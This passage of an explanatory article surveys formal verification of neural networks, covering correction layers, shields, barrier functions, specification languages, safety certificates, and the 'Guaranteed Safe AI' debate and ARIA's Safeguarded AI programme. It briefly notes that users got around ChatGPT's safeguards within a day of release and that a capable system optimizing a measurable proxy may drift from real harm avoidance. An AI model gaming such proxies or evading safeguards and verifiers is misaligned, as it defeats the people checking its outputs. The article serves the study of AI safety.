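| Rule | Training | Rule holds on test data | Examples with a counterexample nearby | Prediction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted expenses must stay below income, and going out below 5% of it | penalty | 93.5% | 97% | squared error 30.5 | 4 minutes |
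| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | squared error 38.4 | 28 hours |
| Loan rule | penalty | 100% | 0.2% | 80.2% correct | 45 seconds |
| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.0% correct | 7 minutes |
| A Beatles song must count as rock or pop | penalty | 99.97% | 42% | 82.5% correct | 2 minutes |
| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.1% correct | 110 minutes |

### What the allowed set has to be like

All the layers that correct an output require a specification of which outputs are allowed for the current input. This is easy to write for a speed limit, but some properties have no formula for the allowed set, so a layer cannot project the output onto it.

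The allowed set must also contain at least one point for every input. If an obstacle requires a car to brake at 5 m/s² and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², no output satisfies both constraints, and CAffNet has no candidates left. In the optimization experiments, the researchers chose the limits so that every problem had a solution. In other applications, someone has to prove that an allowed output always exists. This proof concerns the constraints, not the network's weights, so it is often much easier than verifying the network.

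Finally, the layer has to find an allowed point quickly, because it does so every time the network runs. A tenth of a second may be fast enough for planning deliveries but too slow for controlling a drone.

Local robustness doesn't fit this form because it compares outputs at different inputs. Suppose a network classifies one image as a cat and an almost identical image as a dog. The two outputs violate the property only in combination, so a layer that processes one image at a time can't determine which output to change.

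Developers could force the right label in a small neighbourhood of each image on a fixed list, but that would cover only the listed images. A layer that did the same for new images would need their correct labels, which the network is supposed to predict.

Robustness by construction therefore has to limit how fast the whole network's output can change with its input, as SortNet does, and this can greatly reduce accuracy. A correction layer can even make a network less robust. For example, when two of CAffNet's candidates are equally near, a tiny change in the input can make its output jump from one to the other.

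### From single actions to sequences

A controller may cause an accident even if each of its actions obeys a constraint. A car driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 4 m/s², needs 10²/(2·4) = 12.5 metres to stop. At 10 metres from the wall, the car hasn't hit anything and any braking rate from 0 to 4 m/s² is within the limits, but a crash is already certain. A useful constraint has to keep the car in states from which it can still stop.

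One way to do this is to find a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state, and to require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

for some positive number α. As h gets closer to zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative if it starts out positive. Engineers call h a control barrier function. For many machines, the rate of change of h is a linear function of the action plus a constant. The requirement is then a single linear inequality at each moment, which a projection layer can enforce. HardNet's robot used one such inequality for each obstacle. The difficult part is now to find an h for which an allowed action always exists.

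A shield puts the same idea outside the network. It is a separate program that checks each action before the machine carries it out, and replaces it if necessary. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, used one for a network that balances a pendulum upright. They found that the verifiers of the time couldn't verify such a network over an unlimited period, so they created a simpler controller by imitating it:

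action = −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular velocity

They then looked for a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the simple controller never leaves. To describe this set, they used a polynomial that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. A solver can find the polynomial's coefficients. If the solver fails, the method divides the starting states into smaller regions and creates a separate controller for each.

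The set excludes some states that look safe. A pendulum at 80 degrees hasn't passed the limit of 90, but it may be falling too fast to stop in time.

The simple controller could replace the network, but it may perform worse. A robot with a linear controller can learn to stand up, for example, but not to walk efficiently. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the network by default. At each step, the shield calculates the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the proved set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller acts. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network can be any size and can be retrained without a new proof.

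When the pendulum's limits were tightened from 90 to 30 degrees, the old network was kept and only the shield was replaced. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone let the pendulum reach an unsafe state 41 times. With the new shield this never happened, and the shield replaced only 414 of the five million actions. Across a range of control tasks, shielding typically slowed the system by no more than a few percent.

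The proof depends on a model of the machine. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pendulum's exact equations with polynomials and assumed that the action stays constant during each time step. Their method can allow for disturbances up to a known size. If the real pendulum is heavier than the model, or a gust of wind exceeds the assumed limit, even the simple controller may let the pendulum fall.

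## Properties that are hard to write down

One line is enough to state the pendulum's safety property, that the angle never passes 90 degrees. Many of the things people want from a network can't be stated so briefly. Even a perfect verifier would prove only what its users had managed to write down. Katz and colleagues could write down all ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and one still turned out to be stricter than the engineers needed.

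"The intruder is within 500 metres" is easy to specify, because the distance is one of the network's inputs. "The image shows a pedestrian" is also a condition on the inputs, but nobody knows a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could use it to find pedestrians and wouldn't need to train a network. People use neural networks largely for tasks like this, where they have plenty of examples but lack the definition they would need to write a specification.

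Specifications for such networks therefore describe some other set of images, one that does have a formula.

### Substitutes for "the image shows a pedestrian"

When a property is hard to write down, the usual substitute is to start from a photograph that a person has labelled and consider every picture that can be made by changing each pixel by at most a small amount. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for an object detector that reads pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes 845 objects, each with a position, a label and a confidence. Ladner and colleagues describe the property as holding if, for every allowed change to the picture, at least one proposal still identifies the original object with enough confidence.

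Such a proof covers one photograph and its near copies. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes a step in front of a bright wall, some pixels change by almost the whole range from black to white, so the new picture is far outside the box. A box large enough to contain it would also contain pictures without a pedestrian, because once every pixel may change by half the range, the box around any photograph includes a uniformly grey picture.

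Another substitute uses a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the image. A second network uses the image to estimate the distance. The property is that if the requested distance lies in a certain small range, the estimate lies in a slightly wider one. The distance is easy to specify because it is an input again.

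The proof covers every picture that the generator produces from those inputs, but no others. It also depends on the generator drawing what the inputs specify. Suppose the input specifies an object 20 metres away, the generator draws it at 30, and the second network estimates 20. The property holds, although the estimate is wrong. Developers usually train such a pair of networks together, so shared errors are plausible.

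A generator can also start from a real image. The Marabou team's benchmark uses one that slants handwritten digits, and the property is that a classifier still recognises the digit for a range of slants. People encounter slanted digits in practice, and these can differ from the original by far more than a small box around it allows. However, the generator's learned transformation determines what counts as slanted.

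Text needs a further substitute, because sentences are not points in a space. For each sentence, the safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn several rewordings into embeddings, which are lists of 30 numbers, and puts a box around them. One of its classifiers has to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines.

Such a box may miss some rewordings and also contain sentences with other meanings. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most of its points combine coordinates from different rewordings. If "Do you repair robots?" fell into the box around the rewordings of "Are you a robot?", the specification would require the classifier to treat it as a question about whether the chatbot is a robot, and a proof would guarantee the wrong answer. A rewording that changes the meaning causes the same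 problem, because the box stretches to include it.

### A more expressive specification language

Some clearly defined properties didn't fit the format that verifiers read. The competition has long used VNN-LIB 1.0, which assumes one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor without this restriction.

One might want to prove that raising x never lowers the output of the small network f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y). This is true, because neither ReLU's input falls as x rises. But the property compares two runs, f(x, y) and f(x′, y) with x′ ≥ x. Under version 1.0, users had to merge two copies of the network into one larger network. The verifier then checked a different file from the one that would run, and it could not reuse bounds from one copy for the other. In version 2.0, the user declares a second network and marks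 it as equal to the first.

Users can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights. A network can have several inputs, such as an image and a list of facts about the image. Conditions can refer to the values of hidden units.

Version 2.0 also requires users to state the type of number. If they choose 32-bit floating-point numbers, the property applies to the rounded arithmetic that the computer performs. If they choose "real", the verifier may treat the network as a function of real numbers, and users accept that its verdict may be wrong for the running program. The two choices can give opposite answers for a network with constants of 100 million that cancel only in exact arithmetic.

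Roy and colleagues define the mathematical meaning of every specification and have formalised these definitions in Agda, a program for checking proofs. All the benchmarks in the competition's main track now have a version in the new format. But the language still has no sine or cosine. The developers of one benchmark, on electricity grids, needed these functions to state the grid's physical constraints, so they had to build the functions into the network under test.

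No specification language has a formula for "pedestrian". But a specification can now refer to several networks, so it could require the controller to brake whenever a detector reports a pedestrian. A proof of this property would not cover pedestrians that the detector misses.

### Safety over time

A property of a single decision depends only on the network. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. The property "the robot never hits an obstacle" also depends on how the robot moves.

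A toy heating controller shows why. At temperature T, its network outputs ReLU(20 − T), so it heats only below 20 degrees. Each minute the room loses one degree and gains k degrees per unit of heating:

next T = T − 1 + k · ReLU(20 − T)

The temperature starts between 15 and 22 and should never exceed 22. If k = 1, any temperature below 20 leads to 19, and any temperature from 20 to 22 falls by one degree, so the property always holds. In a smaller room with k = 3, a temperature of 18 leads to 23. The network is the same in both rooms, so analyzing it cannot settle whether the property holds without a model of the room.

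For k = 1, checking one step was enough to cover all future time. The range from 15 to 22 contains every starting temperature and no forbidden one, and the next temperature is always in the range too. The pendulum's shield relied on a set of states with the same features. In more complicated systems, developers can train a second network, h, to describe such a set. They call h a neural safety certificate if it meets two conditions:

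- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- If h is at least 0 in the current state, it is at least 0 in the next one.

For the heater, h(T) = min(T − 15, 22 − T) would do.

These conditions have to hold over the whole state space. A single state from which the system can leave the set breaks the argument, because a run might pass through that state. Checking small boxes around sample states is therefore not enough. In the competition's benchmark, which covers only control tasks with two to six state variables, the developers combined the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one network for each problem. Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since someone now has to verify the certificate.

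Without a certificate, a verifier can bound where the system may be after each step, but these bounds get looser over time. Controllers with memory are even harder to verify because their actions depend on what they have stored. A simple set that contains every memory state the controller can reach usually also contains states it can't reach, so the verifier may report dangers that can't occur.

One competition benchmark uses four numbers to describe what a taxiing aircraft's camera sees, instead of the thousands of state variables that a controller steering from images would seem to need. Two of the numbers give the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two vary the appearance of the scene. A generator turns the four numbers into a picture, from which the controller chooses a steering command. The property is that this command stays within a set margin of the value given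 by a simple linear formula. If the property holds, engineers can study the aircraft's motion using the formula and the margin instead of the network. Their conclusions still depend on the generator and the model of the aircraft.

A model of the surroundings also makes some properties easier to state. In a simulated street, a pedestrian has coordinates, so "the car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian" is a condition on a few numbers. This property can be stated without defining what a pedestrian looks like, although proving it still requires a model of how the street appears to the camera.

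### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to advanced AI in general. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, with a quantitative limit on the risk of harm.

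"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a specification can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs, not to their effects in the world. This makes it hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the user and the world. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying that would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that an easily measured proxy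 for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimizes for it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible specifications on a scale from 0, for none at all, to 7, for a complete description of everything humans might want. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, such as those for ACAS Xu. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which neural networks define some of the terms, so "pedestrian" could mean whatever a certain detector recognises. Verifiers have a separate scale from 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. A formal proof is at level 9, or 10 if it is short enough for a person to read.

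Under the proposal, the verifier can check each of the AI system's outputs, such as a plan or a program, before it takes effect, much as a shield checks a controller's actions. Nobody has to verify the network itself, so it can be any size. The hard part is then getting the world model and the specification right.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every model of the world is imperfect but argue that a guarantee can allow for this. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the property holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = one in a million and a thousand steps, that is 99.9%. But ε has to be estimated, so the limits of statistical guarantees still apply. By the 3/n rule, supporting one in a million takes about three million observed steps without an error, under the same conditions as in later use.

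They also argue that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that the world is predictable enough to model. But to carry out a harmful plan, a system needs to predict only that plan's consequences, while a guarantee requires a valid bound for every plan the system might propose. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

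### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that formal safety guarantees are out of reach in the near term for the threats that matter most, mainly because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain bugs, but this didn't show that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating all of the software risk would lower a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

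Dickson also considers the most serious threats too complex to model. One proposal is to prove that a machine for making DNA can't produce anything harmful. According to Dickson, predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require a physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's starting state, and a multi-year project had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

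Misinformation may be even harder to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developers can't know what context its answers will appear in.

Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon solve the earlier problems of modelling and specification. Even a valid proof might be of little use to someone who can't tell whether it applies to the system they are using. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system.

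In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

### The replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers that a model can be useful without being exact. It only has to allow everything that can really happen, and it may also allow some things that can't. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. This applies the idea of a relaxation to the world instead of a ReLU.

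For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could interact with the proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus can't infect people. Checking this would take far less computation than simulating a body, although Ammann says it is still too hard today. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson's examples include DNA that someone inserts directly into a human cell, and such DNA doesn't need viral proteins to get in.

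Other replies point out that the proposals are narrower than Dickson suggests. Agustín Martinez Suñe notes that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on a probability. Another commenter points out that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesis machines that can't make certain pathogens, not machines that can't make anything harmful. One can specify that a machine must refuse every sequence on a list, but this doesn't protect against a new pathogen.

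Steve Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter agrees that this could work for a program's own behaviour, but argues that it could not work for the program's effects on everything else. Suppose a program must never trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. A series of ordinary requests might trigger it, and nobody can write a specification that rules this out without knowing what the bug is.

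Ammann also recommends monitors that compare the real system with the model and switch to a safer backup when the two diverge. One critic objected that a real guarantee would make monitors pointless. This seems too strong, because the proof depends on the model, and a monitor tests whether the model still applies. The same critic thinks useful models of this kind are infeasible. Someone also asked in a comment how anyone would build a model of human psychology, and Ammann's examples don't show how.

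The two sides disagree less about chatbots. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Ammann expects it to work best in areas where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains. How far it can extend beyond such areas remains in dispute.

### Work up to late 2026

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024. Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann has since taken over. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only with a verifier checking its outputs.

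The programme has since changed its plans. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on such a scheme had become less likely. General AI models had also improved so quickly that the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. ARIA cancelled the part that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the systems to be modelled are mostly software.

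Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find gaps in a specification, for example by generating surprising cases the specification allows.

Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the task, which exists for addition but not for recognising a pedestrian.

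Formal verification already has practical successes in ordinary software. In the reply to critics, Ammann cites seL4, a fully verified operating system core, and a programme of the US research agency DARPA that showed formal methods can eliminate exploitable bugs. Such work has been hard to extend to more software because it has needed so much expert labour. Ammann notes in the 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI that AI agents can write more code in an hour than a team of people once produced in months. Safeguarded AI therefore aims to have AI agents produce the proofs too.

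Software suits this kind of proof because the rules of the programming language define exactly what each instruction does, and a property such as "no memory error" has a precise meaning. Users don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a separate program can check it. But the proof applies only to the software. It doesn't limit what the AI system will write in its next program or say in its next conversation.
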